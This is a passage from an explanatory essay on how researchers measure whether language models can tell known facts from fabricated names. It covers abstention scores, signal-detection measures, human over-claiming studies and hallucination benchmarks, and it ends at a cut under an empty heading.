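Yang and colleagues devised a score that separates the two. Their prudence score, P, is roughly the share of questions the model can't answer correctly that it declines. Their over-conservativeness score, O, is the share of the questions it used to answer correctly that it now declines. The honesty score combines them:

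H = ½[P + (1 − O)].

H is one half for a model that always abstains (P = 1, O = 1) and for one that never abstains (P = 0, O = 0). A model that abstains at random on, say, 30 per cent of questions also scores one half on average, and no policy that ignores the question can do better. To score higher, a model has to abstain more often where it lacks the answer than where it has it.

The trained-response argument is weakest at explaining why a model responds differently to unfamiliar names. A model computes its reply from the prompt and its weights. If two prompts differ only in the crater's name, and the model describes Chicxulub but says it doesn't know of a Marathon crater, the two names must have led to different internal states before the replies diverged. Tuning can attach the words "I don't know" to such a difference, and can perhaps sharpen it, but developers can't list every name someone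 might invent. Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can therefore teach it to do so selectively only if unfamiliar names produce internal states with something in common.

Cheng and colleagues found signs that the difference was there before they trained anything. Llama-2-7b-chat hardly ever said "I don't know" or "not sure" in its ordinary replies. But when they put an instruction before each question to reply only "I don't know" if it didn't know, the model refused 92 per cent of the questions about artificial entities and 54 per cent of the trivia questions that it couldn't reliably answer, with no extra training. It still answered 37 per cent of all the trivia questions correctly, so it wasn't refusing everything. Someone judging the model by its usual replies would have been at least partly wrong to conclude that it couldn't tell what it didn't know. The models in Zhang and colleagues'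 comparison were given much the same option and rarely used it, but those were base models and models tuned only to answer test questions, with little training in following instructions.

The cues a model uses to decide which questions to refuse may have little to do with its own memory. The name may look odd, or the question may belong to a type that most models get wrong. Two results from Zhang and colleagues show how hard it is to separate these possibilities. They measured the probability each base model assigned to the text of the training questions, and in 13 of 15 comparisons it was lower for the questions the model got wrong, which suggests a difference within the model. But they also gave the questions to GPT-3.5, and in 13 of 15 comparisons its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller models had got wrong. Questions that are hard for one model are largely hard for others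 too, so a model could learn which ones to refuse without relying on anything specific to itself.

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse questions that two other models, Mistral and Baichuan2, couldn't answer. If refusal depended only on how hard a question is, labels based on those models' answers might work nearly as well as labels based on Llama's own. The table gives the refusal rates, calculated from the shares they report.

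| Whose gaps supplied the training labels | Refused, of questions Llama 2 didn't know | Refused, of questions Llama 2 knew | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's own | 84% | 43% | 41 points |
| Mistral's | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
| Baichuan2's | 97% | 81% | 16 points |

The gap is widest with the model's own labels, as we would expect if refusal draws on the model's own knowledge. But Mistral's and Baichuan2's label sets contained many refusals, which also made the model more cautious in general, and the gap has to shrink as both refusal rates approach 100 per cent. A fair test would use label sets with equal numbers of refusals.

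Conditional abstention counts as tracking, the weakest of the four grades of self-knowledge, if the abstentions match what the model can and can't recall. Llama 2 met that standard imperfectly after training on its own labels. Its abstentions still count even though developers taught it to abstain, since people also have to learn when to say "I don't know".

Conditional abstention shows that the reply depends on some internal difference, but a rough sense of which names are famous would be enough to produce that difference. Registration also requires the reply to depend on a state that reflects whether this particular fact is available. The results from Llama 2 suggest registration but don't establish it.

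Even so, these results weaken the claim that a model's replies reflect only its training. If a model abstains even slightly more often when it can't recall something, its replies carry some information about what it can tell about its own knowledge, as well as about what its developers rewarded. For a single answer, though, the trained-response explanation still mostly holds.

### What each reading predicts

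A fair comparison of the readings needs experiments for which they predict different results. The table shows what the strong form of each reading predicts, though mixed results are possible. In the last row, a model that relies on fame might do no better than the observer and still have tracking.

| Experiment | Self-knowledge reading | Trained-response reading |
|---|---|---|
| Matched real and fabricated names, in the same wording | A model that invents details also fails to separate the two sets on other measures, such as stated confidence | Rewarding abstention raises refusals for both sets alike |
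| Base models before and after tuning | Where tuning changes the replies, the ability to separate known from unknown names changes with them | Tuning changes the replies, while that ability can stay as it was |
| Internal signals | A model that invents details has no usable internal difference between known and unknown names | Such a model may have one all the same, and its reply doesn't reveal it |
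| Planted facts about some made-up names | The model answers about those names and abstains on the rest, with no new training in when to abstain | The model gives both groups the same kind of reply until tuning rewards a different one |
| Comparison with an outside observer | The model predicts its own recall better than an observer who sees only the question | An observer who knows what tuning rewarded predicts the replies just as well |

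## Telling known from unknown versus being ready to say "I don't know"

A model may claim to know a name because it has good evidence, or because it claims knowledge whenever it is in doubt. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when testing people. A volunteer listening for a faint tone may report it often because of sharp hearing or a habit of saying yes. Signal detection theory uses one number to measure the ability and another to measure the habit.

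### Hits, false alarms and a threshold

Suppose a researcher asks a model about many craters, half of them real and half fabricated, and records whether the model claims to know each one. The hit rate is the share of real craters the model claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fabricated craters it claims to know.

In the theory, each name produces some internal evidence that the model knows it. Real names produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the name of an obscure real crater can produce less than a familiar-sounding fabricated name. The model claims to know a crater when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for real names and the average for fabricated ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of that threshold.

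The researcher can calculate both without observing the evidence, given one assumption: that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of name, with the same spread. Take that spread (one standard deviation) as the unit. Put the average for fabricated names at 0, so that the average for real names is d′, and let k be the threshold. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0, while z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) about −1.28. Then

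z(false-alarm rate) = −k

z(hit rate) = d′ − k.

Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Adding them gives d′ − 2k, and multiplying by −½ gives the criterion:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = k − d′/2.

The criterion, c, is therefore how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two averages. At c = 0, the model has no bias toward either answer. A negative c means it claims knowledge on weak evidence, and a positive c means it needs strong evidence to do so.

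Here are three imaginary models, unrelated to the Model A and Model B that Kalai and colleagues described.

| Model | Real craters it claims to know | Fabricated craters it claims to know | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |

d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 for A and 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 for B, so they are equally good at separating real craters from fabricated ones. If A's threshold rose by about one unit, A would behave exactly like B. C rarely claims to know anything, but it can't separate real craters from fabricated ones at all.

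If we ask each model only about the Marathon crater, A has a 60 per cent chance of passing. B and C each have a 90 per cent chance, although B can tell known from unknown and C can't. A can also tell them apart, yet it is four times as likely as C to fail. Failing doesn't prove ability either, since a model that claimed to know 40 per cent of both kinds of crater would have a d′ of 0 and fail as often as A.

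A pass shows only that the model doesn't claim to know every fabricated crater, and a failure shows only that it claims to know some. Asking about a hundred fabricated craters would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is useful for knowing how often an assistant will invent things. But d′ can't be calculated from fabricated craters alone, because it also requires a hit rate.

The choice of real craters also affects d′. If they are all as famous as Chicxulub, every decent model will claim to know nearly all of them, and any differences in d′ will come from false alarms alone. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had received, because every model recognised almost all of its own. If the craters are too obscure, a model may never have learned about one such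 as Maple Creek, and its honest "I don't know" is scored as a miss.

Perfect scores are also a problem because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. To avoid this, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of questions. With no false alarms on 20 fabricated craters, the corrected rate is 0.5/21, and z is about −1.98. With none on 1,000, z is about −3.29. The longer test therefore gives a d′ that is 1.3 higher, although neither test had a false alarm. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which tested whether models can match names across writing systems, reports one false alarm in 3,606 trials under one condition and fourteen under another. The thirteen extra false alarms alone lower d′ by about 0.7.

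### Measurements on trivia questions

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, measured d′ with TriviaQA, a set of short-answer factual questions, such as which city the actor David Soul comes from. They asked a model each question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so that it couldn't stand by what it had just written. A hit is a "yes" to a question that the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a "yes" to one that it gets wrong.

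The table shows their results for three commercial models from late 2025. The hit rates, false-alarm rates and criteria are calculated from the shares they report. Raw agreement is the percentage of questions on which the model said "yes" and answered correctly or said "no" and answered incorrectly.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | −1.21 | 84.7% |
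| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 52% | 0.95 | −0.54 | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | −1.54 | 90.7% |

Gemini has the highest raw agreement and the lowest d′. In every 1,000 questions, it answered about 927 correctly and 73 wrongly. It said it knew the answer to 899 of the 927, but also to 65 of the 73. Its agreement is high because it usually answered correctly and nearly always said it knew the answer. Saying "yes" to every question would have raised its agreement to 92.7 per cent, and would have raised the other two models' agreement too.

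Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when a model gets most questions wrong. Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly and claimed to know only 18 per cent. Because "no" was usually the correct response, its raw agreement was 62.7 per cent, slightly above the 61.7 per cent of the larger Qwen2.5 7B. Its d′ was 0.29, less than half the larger model's 0.64. Gemma3 4B had the lowest d′ of the small models, at 0.04, close to model C's.

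GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a real pair like models A and B. Their sensitivity was almost the same, but Claude was much less ready to claim knowledge. It said "no" to 16 per cent of the questions it could answer, compared with 5 per cent for GPT. It also claimed to know the answers to about half of the questions it got wrong, compared with more than three quarters for GPT. Claude would therefore seem to have much better self-knowledge than GPT if we counted only false alarms, and much worse if we counted only hits.

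This d′ measures how well a model separates questions it answers correctly from questions it answers wrongly, not how well it separates real names from fabricated ones, since TriviaQA asks about real things. The two tasks may differ greatly in difficulty. A model could have strong evidence that the name "Marathon crater" is new to it and very little evidence that it has the wrong city for David Soul. A d′ of 0.95 on trivia therefore doesn't predict how often Claude would invent a crater.

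How the question is asked also matters. Park and colleagues gave the Qwen models the direct question again, with an instruction to return "I don't know" if they didn't know. For Qwen2.5 7B, all three results (whether the direct answer was right, the earlier "yes" or "no", and the choice to answer or abstain) agreed on only 35 per cent of questions. Three coin tosses would agree 25 per cent of the time. So what a model says about its knowledge in one format poorly predicts whether it will abstain in another, at least for models of this size.

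### How far to trust the comparison

A model with more information about a question also has more to base its confidence on. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that comparing models' confidence without allowing for this may only measure which model is better at the task. They recommend meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need in the main task to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ in that task shows how much of the available information the ratings used. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Every ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the models used much of the information they had, but never all of it.

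That correction doesn't work for open-ended trivia questions. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that meta-d′ requires a main task with two alternatives. But a difference in accuracy can't explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, since both answered about 93 per cent of the questions correctly.

Cacioli tested four older open models on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 others. The measure of confidence was the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its answer. This measure is graded, so there is no need to pick a threshold. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA the four models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Gemma 2 answered the most questions correctly but had the lowest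 AUROC.

Two of Cacioli's findings are reasons for caution about small differences in d′. First, d′ assumes equal spread, but in these models the ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for right ones ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. When the spreads differ, d′ changes somewhat as the threshold moves, so the near-identical figures for GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose thresholds are far apart, don't prove that their abilities are identical. Second, the original automatic grader failed to recognise 53 per cent of one model's correct answers, as judged by people, mainly because it missed correct answers inside longer sentences. After a correction, Mistral's model fell from first to third of the four in how informative its confidence was.

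Servajean and Servajean also tested whether a prompt could move the criterion. All three models gave one of the two answers less readily when told that it carried a high risk. The models were judging sentences, not their own knowledge, but the penalties stated in Kalai and colleagues' test had a similar effect, and so do rewards in training.

### Would any person pass?

The Hacker News poster said a two-year-old would correctly answer "I don't know". Psychologists and pollsters have run much the same test on people older than that since at least the 1970s, and many of those tested gave an answer instead of saying they didn't know.

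Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave 137 Canadian students a list of 150 names, events, books, scientific terms and products, and asked how familiar each was, from 0 for "never heard of it" to 6 for "know it very well". Thirty of the items didn't exist. The students claimed at least some familiarity with 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the made-up ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about 0.41. The positive c means the students were inclined to say no.

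A 1972 consumer survey used only made-up items, as the crater question does. Paulhus and colleagues objected that this discards the information in people's answers about real items, and that people who claim to know more of the made-up items often claim to know more of the real ones too. They scored sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity correlated with scores on an intelligence test, while readiness to claim knowledge correlated with narcissism.

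Instructions changed the students' readiness to say "I don't know", as they do with models. In another experiment, students who had read a warning that some items didn't exist claimed to know less than students who had read only that some items were very difficult. Another group, told to make as good an impression as possible, claimed to know more, even though they knew that some items were made up.

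People who believe they are experts are less ready to say "I don't know". Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts that don't exist, regardless of how much they actually knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* lists the three invented concepts: pre-rated stocks, fixed-rate deduction and annualized credit. To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes such claims, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz to make them feel they knew the subject. These people then claimed to know non-existent places, such as Cashmere, Oregon, more often than people who had taken a hard quiz or none. (There is a Cashmere in neighbouring Washington, so a few of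 them may have half-remembered a real town.) People who know a subject well have better grounds for doubting an unfamiliar name, since they would probably have heard of it if it were real, but people who merely felt expert were more likely to claim they knew it.

Pollsters found something similar with laws. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of such research, reports that 33 per cent of a Cincinnati-area sample took a side. In a national survey, 26 to 31 per cent gave opinions on two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that respondents hardly distinguished an invented law from a real one they had never heard of.

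Like "Tell me about the Marathon crater", a survey question about a fake law presupposes that its subject exists and doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, attribute the answers largely to pressure from the wording and from how interviewers treat "don't know". In one of Bishop's experiments, according to HuffPost's *Beware*, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24 to 4 per cent. The option mostly made people readier to say "don't know" rather than better at recognising a fake law. Smith notes that offering "don't know" typically raises its use by 20 to 25 percentage points on ordinary survey questions too.

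Smith gives three common reasons for such answers, and each has a parallel among the replies about the crater. Some people mistake the invented thing for a real one, as a model might when it describes Marathon Valley under the wrong name. Others work out a likely meaning from the words, and others answer blindly to avoid admitting ignorance. In *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that British respondents mostly worked out a meaning rather than answering at random.

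These studies refute the claim that any person would pass, at least for adults, but they don't test it for two-year-olds. They also don't show that people invent as much as models do, because ticking a box or favouring repeal takes far less invention than supplying a crater's location, age and diameter. The closest example to a description comes from 2013, when HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the survey and also asked what the Public Affairs Act was about. Seventeen per cent of respondents chose one of three invented descriptions, and the rest said "none of the above" or that they weren't sure.

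Some models have done better than the students. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT twice scored perfectly on an over-claiming questionnaire, after which the researchers dropped the measure. The result is hard to interpret because psychologists had published discussions of the technique for years, and the model's training data may have included information about the made-up items.

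### The price of fewer errors

Developers can reduce a model's false claims by raising its threshold for answering or by improving its sensitivity. Raising the threshold also makes the model withhold some correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models learning more facts, and that models have improved less at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that making this distinction is inherently difficult.

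The argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence, and likewise for every other level. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

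Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25 per cent of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5 per cent by abstaining, it had to give up 52 per cent of its correct answers. The formula for d′ gives the same figure if the 5 per cent counts errors among all the questions asked. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get 250 wrong and could give only 50 of those wrong answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.2, for which z is −0.84. With equal spreads, AUROC is the share of a bell curve below d′/√2, so an AUROC of 0.71 means a d′ of about 0.78. Then z(hit rate) is −0.84 + 0.78 = −0.06, and the hit rate is 48 per cent. The model keeps about 357 of its 750 correct answers, and about one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong.

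A higher AUROC reduces the loss of correct answers. Yona and colleagues put that loss at about 28 per cent for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5 per cent only from 0.95 upwards. Published results on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Many of those come from older models such as GPT-4, but the newer models in Park and colleagues' test are consistent with that range, since a d′ of 0.95 corresponds, by the same conversion, to an AUROC of about 0.75.

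These figures describe what researchers have achieved so far and don't prove a limit. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that models hold more information about the truth of their answers than current methods extract, though they doubt that this information covers every obscure fact. Park and colleagues' results partly support both views. Their training raised the d′ of five small models from between 0.04 and 0.64 to about 0.9 or 1.0, so a low score can reflect a lack of training, but none of the five got much beyond 1.

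Yona and colleagues propose that models answer with an appropriate degree of doubt instead of either stating an answer flatly or declining to give one. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations. This would help with an obscure birthday, where "possibly in May, but I'm not sure" may give the user a lead worth checking. It helps less with the Marathon crater, because the crater is made up, so any location is wrong and even "perhaps in Ontario" sends the user looking for it.

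Fabricated names may also be easier to detect than wrong answers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, separated real from fabricated entities with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in four open models. Those scores are mostly above the range for separating right answers from wrong ones, although the probe may do better than the model's own replies because it has access to the model's internals. The probe also measures something narrower than knowledge, since a model may recognize an entity without knowing any usable facts about it. A model could therefore have strong evidence that "Marathon crater" is unfamiliar and still be unable to tell whether the diameter it gives for Maple Creek is right.

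## What fabricated names test: familiarity, plausibility and recall

Any details a model gives about a fabricated name are wrong, so replies that include them are easy to grade. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a model can reject a name without trying to recall it. A model can also accept a fabricated name because it resembles a real one. Unless researchers control for both possibilities, the score may be a poor measure of what the model knows about its own knowledge.

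### Rejecting a name without searching memory

Some names sound invented. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, made up 200 names for bacteria, in four sets of 50 that range from silly to realistic:

| How they built the name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus, invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
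| Invented genus, real species | Pseudobacterium coli |

A model can reject Blue Apple using only the rule that bacteria have Latin-style names. Escherichia phantasmus fits that rule, so to reject it the model has to recognize that it has never encountered this combination.

The researchers asked 57 models whether their knowledge of each bacterium was limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also offered "NA", for no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5 per cent of their replies, and the weakest in about 65 per cent. If "limited" also counts as an error, the range becomes 0.5 to 92 per cent. That count is harsh because one version of the question offered no lower answer, and a model that knows the genus Escherichia knows a little about anything in it. Both ranges pool the four sets, so they don't show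 how much a realistic name raises the error rate.

Another way to make names sound real is to copy the spelling of real ones. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used names from a character n-gram Markov chain, a program that writes a name one letter at a time. It counts which letters follow each short run of letters in a list of real names, then picks each new letter with probability

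P(letter | preceding run) = (times the letter follows that run) / (times any letter follows that run).

This method produced the city name Norminsk, which sounds Russian. But the test statement places Norminsk in "Jamoates", which is also an invented name. Most models know every country, so a model can reject the statement without considering Norminsk. "Dostab is a scencer" has the same weakness, since "scencer" isn't an English word. Dies and colleagues wanted statements about which a model should suspend belief, and these serve that purpose. A test of self-knowledge would need statements with only one invented part each, and rare real names that sound just as odd for comparison.

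The question can also sound like a trick. The instructions for writing false-premise questions in *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test for assistants that search the web, advise that such a trap "works best when it sounds like a normal user question". *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows how much the style of a question can matter. A measure based on models' internal states almost perfectly separated the answerable and unanswerable questions that Yin and colleagues compiled, scoring 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of that success was specific to the test set. The measure did only moderately well on real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. When asked directly whether the assumptions were sound, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84. The remedy is to take both kinds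 of question from the same source, or to put real and fabricated names into identical wording.

A published test can end up in the training text of later models. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, report that this has happened to TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and that it no longer separates good models from bad. They therefore generate new names each time they run their own test. The models' rankings stayed consistent across three sets of names, so changing the names does little harm. However, a developer could still train a model on thousands of examples made by the same method, and the model might learn to recognise the method.

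Models also refuse some subjects altogether. Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models gave no information about invented medicines, but the models wouldn't discuss real medicines either. Researchers who asked only about invented medicines would mistake this general caution for self-knowledge. They can tell the two apart by asking the same questions about real medicines.

Finally, the way researchers select names can make a test too easy. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) began with 156 real, fictional and made-up entities, and a web search found no match for any of the made-up ones. The researchers then dropped the five that the model Llama 3.3 70B misclassified as real or unreal, four of which were made up, because they needed clear cases to study how beliefs transfer between versions of a model. But anyone who used the remaining 47 made-up names to test whether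 Llama 3.3 can spot a fabrication would overestimate its ability, because the made-up names it had misclassified were excluded.

### Accepting a name because it resembles a real one

A model that describes Marathon Valley when asked about the Marathon crater has recalled something real and either missed the difference in names or not mentioned it. If a grader marks the reply as an invention, the score overstates how often the model invents things. *PhantomBench* calls this silent substitution when the model doesn't tell the user about the switch. In one example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" explained the death-inducing signaling complex, a real term from cell biology. To separate substitution from invention, graders have to check whether the details in a reply belong to a real thing with a similar name, and score those replies separately.

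Bang and colleagues' results suggest that names built from real parts are especially hard to reject. They made one set of 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the names against databases. For the other set, they used language models to generate 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and confirmed with a web search that none of them existed. Because models often recognise their own inventions as unreal, two models proposed names and a third combined them.

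All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested accepted more of the mixed names than of the brainstormed ones, although the text accompanying the results mistakenly states the reverse. GPT-4o treated 66 per cent of the mixed names as real, compared with 19 per cent of the brainstormed names. For Llama 3.1 405B, the most cautious model, the figures were 11 and 2 per cent. The way the researchers built the names may not explain the whole difference, because the subjects differ too. Many obscure plants are probably missing from a model's training data, so guessing that an unfamiliar Latin name belongs to a real plant would often be right.

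### What PhantomBench counts

The largest of these tests, *PhantomBench*, contains 62,411 fabricated names. For technical terms, a program replaces half the words in a real term with other words, some of which blend existing words. For example, it changes "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, places and creative works, the program joins a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a distinctive word from another name, such as "Wagner".

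The researchers then searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents for training language models, and discarded any name that appeared even once. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates, or 28 per cent, so anyone who makes up a crater name without this check runs a real risk of picking one that exists. The check is imperfect because the collection stops in 2023 and most of the models tested were trained on other text, which may contain some of the names. But a web search flagged only 4.6 per cent of a sample as existing, and removing those names hardly changed the results.

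Two people rated a sample of the invented names alongside some rare real ones. They found the invented events and works about as plausible as the real ones but less specific, at 2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale. Some, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", read more like a muddled phrase than a title. Across seven models, the models tended to invent facts more often when a name was more plausible. The correlations were only about 0.2, so most of the variation has other causes.

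The 86.7 per cent in the abstract comes from one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and one kind of question, about what a name means. Press reports and summaries may quote it as a typical rate of hallucination. Six of the 23 models answered questions about the full set of names. On average, those six invented a meaning for 33.4 per cent of the names and, when asked directly, said that 16.2 per cent existed.

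The wording of the question mattered even more for some other models. The table shows the percentage of replies that treated a made-up event, place or work as real, for a subset of 1,200 names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 38 | 26 | 34 |
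| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS accepted 5 per cent of these names when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80 per cent of them when the question assumed that they did. It seems the model could tell the names were made up, though the locations alone would suggest otherwise. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for the trained-response reading, but it isn't decisive, because a model could also reach 5 per cent by denying the existence of anything obscure, real or not.

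To find out how models treat obscure things that exist, the researchers also asked about real names with at most 15 appearances in Dolma, and about common ones with at least 500. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for made-up names correlated strongly with those for rare names (0.78) and weakly with those for common names (0.31). Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a cautious model will abstain more on both made-up and rare names. But the kinds of abstention were also similar for made-up and rare names, and different for common ones. These models seem to respond mainly to how often a name appeared in their training data, which is weak evidence of whether the thing exists.

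Abstentions can still contain false information about something related, as the researchers found in 17 per cent of the 64 they read. In one reply that counted as a success under the test's rules, Mistral 7B said an invented "Delta Air train crash" wasn't widely known, then described a different accident, which the researchers also marked as a hallucination.

### A familiar question is not a remembered answer

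Psychologists have long separated familiarity from recall in people. A "feeling of knowing" is the sense that one knows an answer before, or without, producing it. It may arise because part of the answer has already come to mind, or because the words of the question are familiar. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, found that the first quick feeling depends on how familiar the question's terms are and isn't just early partial recall of the answer.

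Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated the effects of familiarity with a cue from those of being able to retrieve the answer. People learned pairs of words, where the first word would later serve as the cue for the second. Some people had to generate the second word instead of reading it, which improved their recall but did not strengthen their feeling of knowing. Half of the cue words had also appeared earlier, in a task where people rated how pleasant words were. This earlier exposure strengthened the feeling of knowing for those pairs but didn't improve recall. In a third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, exposure to either the question's terms or the answer after a first attempt at recall strengthened the feeling. That experiment had difficulties, which a fourth one remedied. Schwartz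 and Metcalfe concluded that familiarity with the cue strengthens the feeling of knowing, while being better able to retrieve the answer does not.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, proposed that both explanations are right. In their account, familiarity with the question affects the feeling of knowing early, and partial information that comes to mind affects it later, but only when the question is familiar enough.

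On this account, a person who hears "Marathon crater" might feel at first that they know it, because both words are familiar, then search their memory and perhaps come up with the race, the Greek town or the valley on Mars. With "Norminsk", they would probably stop at once. If language models work in a similar way, the two names test different things, even though both are made up. The experiments with people can't show that models work this way, but they do show that people judge whether they have met a name separately from whether they can produce a fact about it, and a test can easily confuse the two judgements.

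Familiarity with the parts of a name could also explain a result in *PhantomBench*. SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts, invented answers to about 90 per cent of questions about made-up legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for a general model from the same family. The extra training may have made the words in "reversion nullius" more familiar, much as feeling expert made people claim knowledge of financial terms that don't exist. But MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, invented answers about made-up medical terms 47 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the general version. Extra training in a field therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to invent answers, and the way developers tuned each model may matter as much.

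### Why facts about real things are the harder test

A fabricated name is unfamiliar, so a model can correctly reject it just by checking whether it recognizes the name. The same check can mislead for a real but obscure crater such as Maple Creek, because recognizing the name would make the model more likely to give a diameter it hasn't retained, much as ChatGPT guessed a real musician's birthday.

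Bang and colleagues' results allow a comparison. Besides the fabricated names, they gave the same 13 models 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, which nearly all models have read. One asks who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. For each model, they report how often it declined to answer, how often its answers were wrong and how often it was right. From these figures we can work out how often a model abstained when it didn't give the right answer:

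share declined = r / [r + (1 − r)w],

where r is the share of all questions it declined and w is the share of its answers that were wrong. GPT-4o declined 4.13 per cent of the questions and got 45.15 per cent of the rest wrong, so the share is 0.0413 / (0.0413 + 0.9587 × 0.4515), or about 9 per cent. The table sets this beside the share of fabricated names that each model declined to describe.

| Model | Brainstormed businesses, events and products | Mixed species and medicines | Real questions it didn't answer correctly |
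|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 34% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89% | 52% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98% | 89% | 83% |

GPT-4o declined to answer questions about four in five of the brainstormed names, but when it didn't know the answer to a question about a real thing, it nearly always gave a wrong one. All 13 models abstained more often on the brainstormed names than on the questions about real things that they failed. On the mixed names, seven models abstained more often than on those failed questions, and six, including Claude 3 Sonnet, abstained less often. A fabricated name can therefore be as hard as a real one if it has familiar parts and belongs to a subject with many obscure members.

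The comparison isn't exact, because the real questions ask for one precise fact while the others invite a general description, and because a model may have declined some questions it could have answered. A high figure in the last column also doesn't prove good self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57 per cent of all the real questions and answered only 32 per cent correctly, so it may have declined many that it could have answered. Still, GPT-4o's 81 and 9 per cent are so far apart that the first figure is a poor guide to the second.

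### What recent models do

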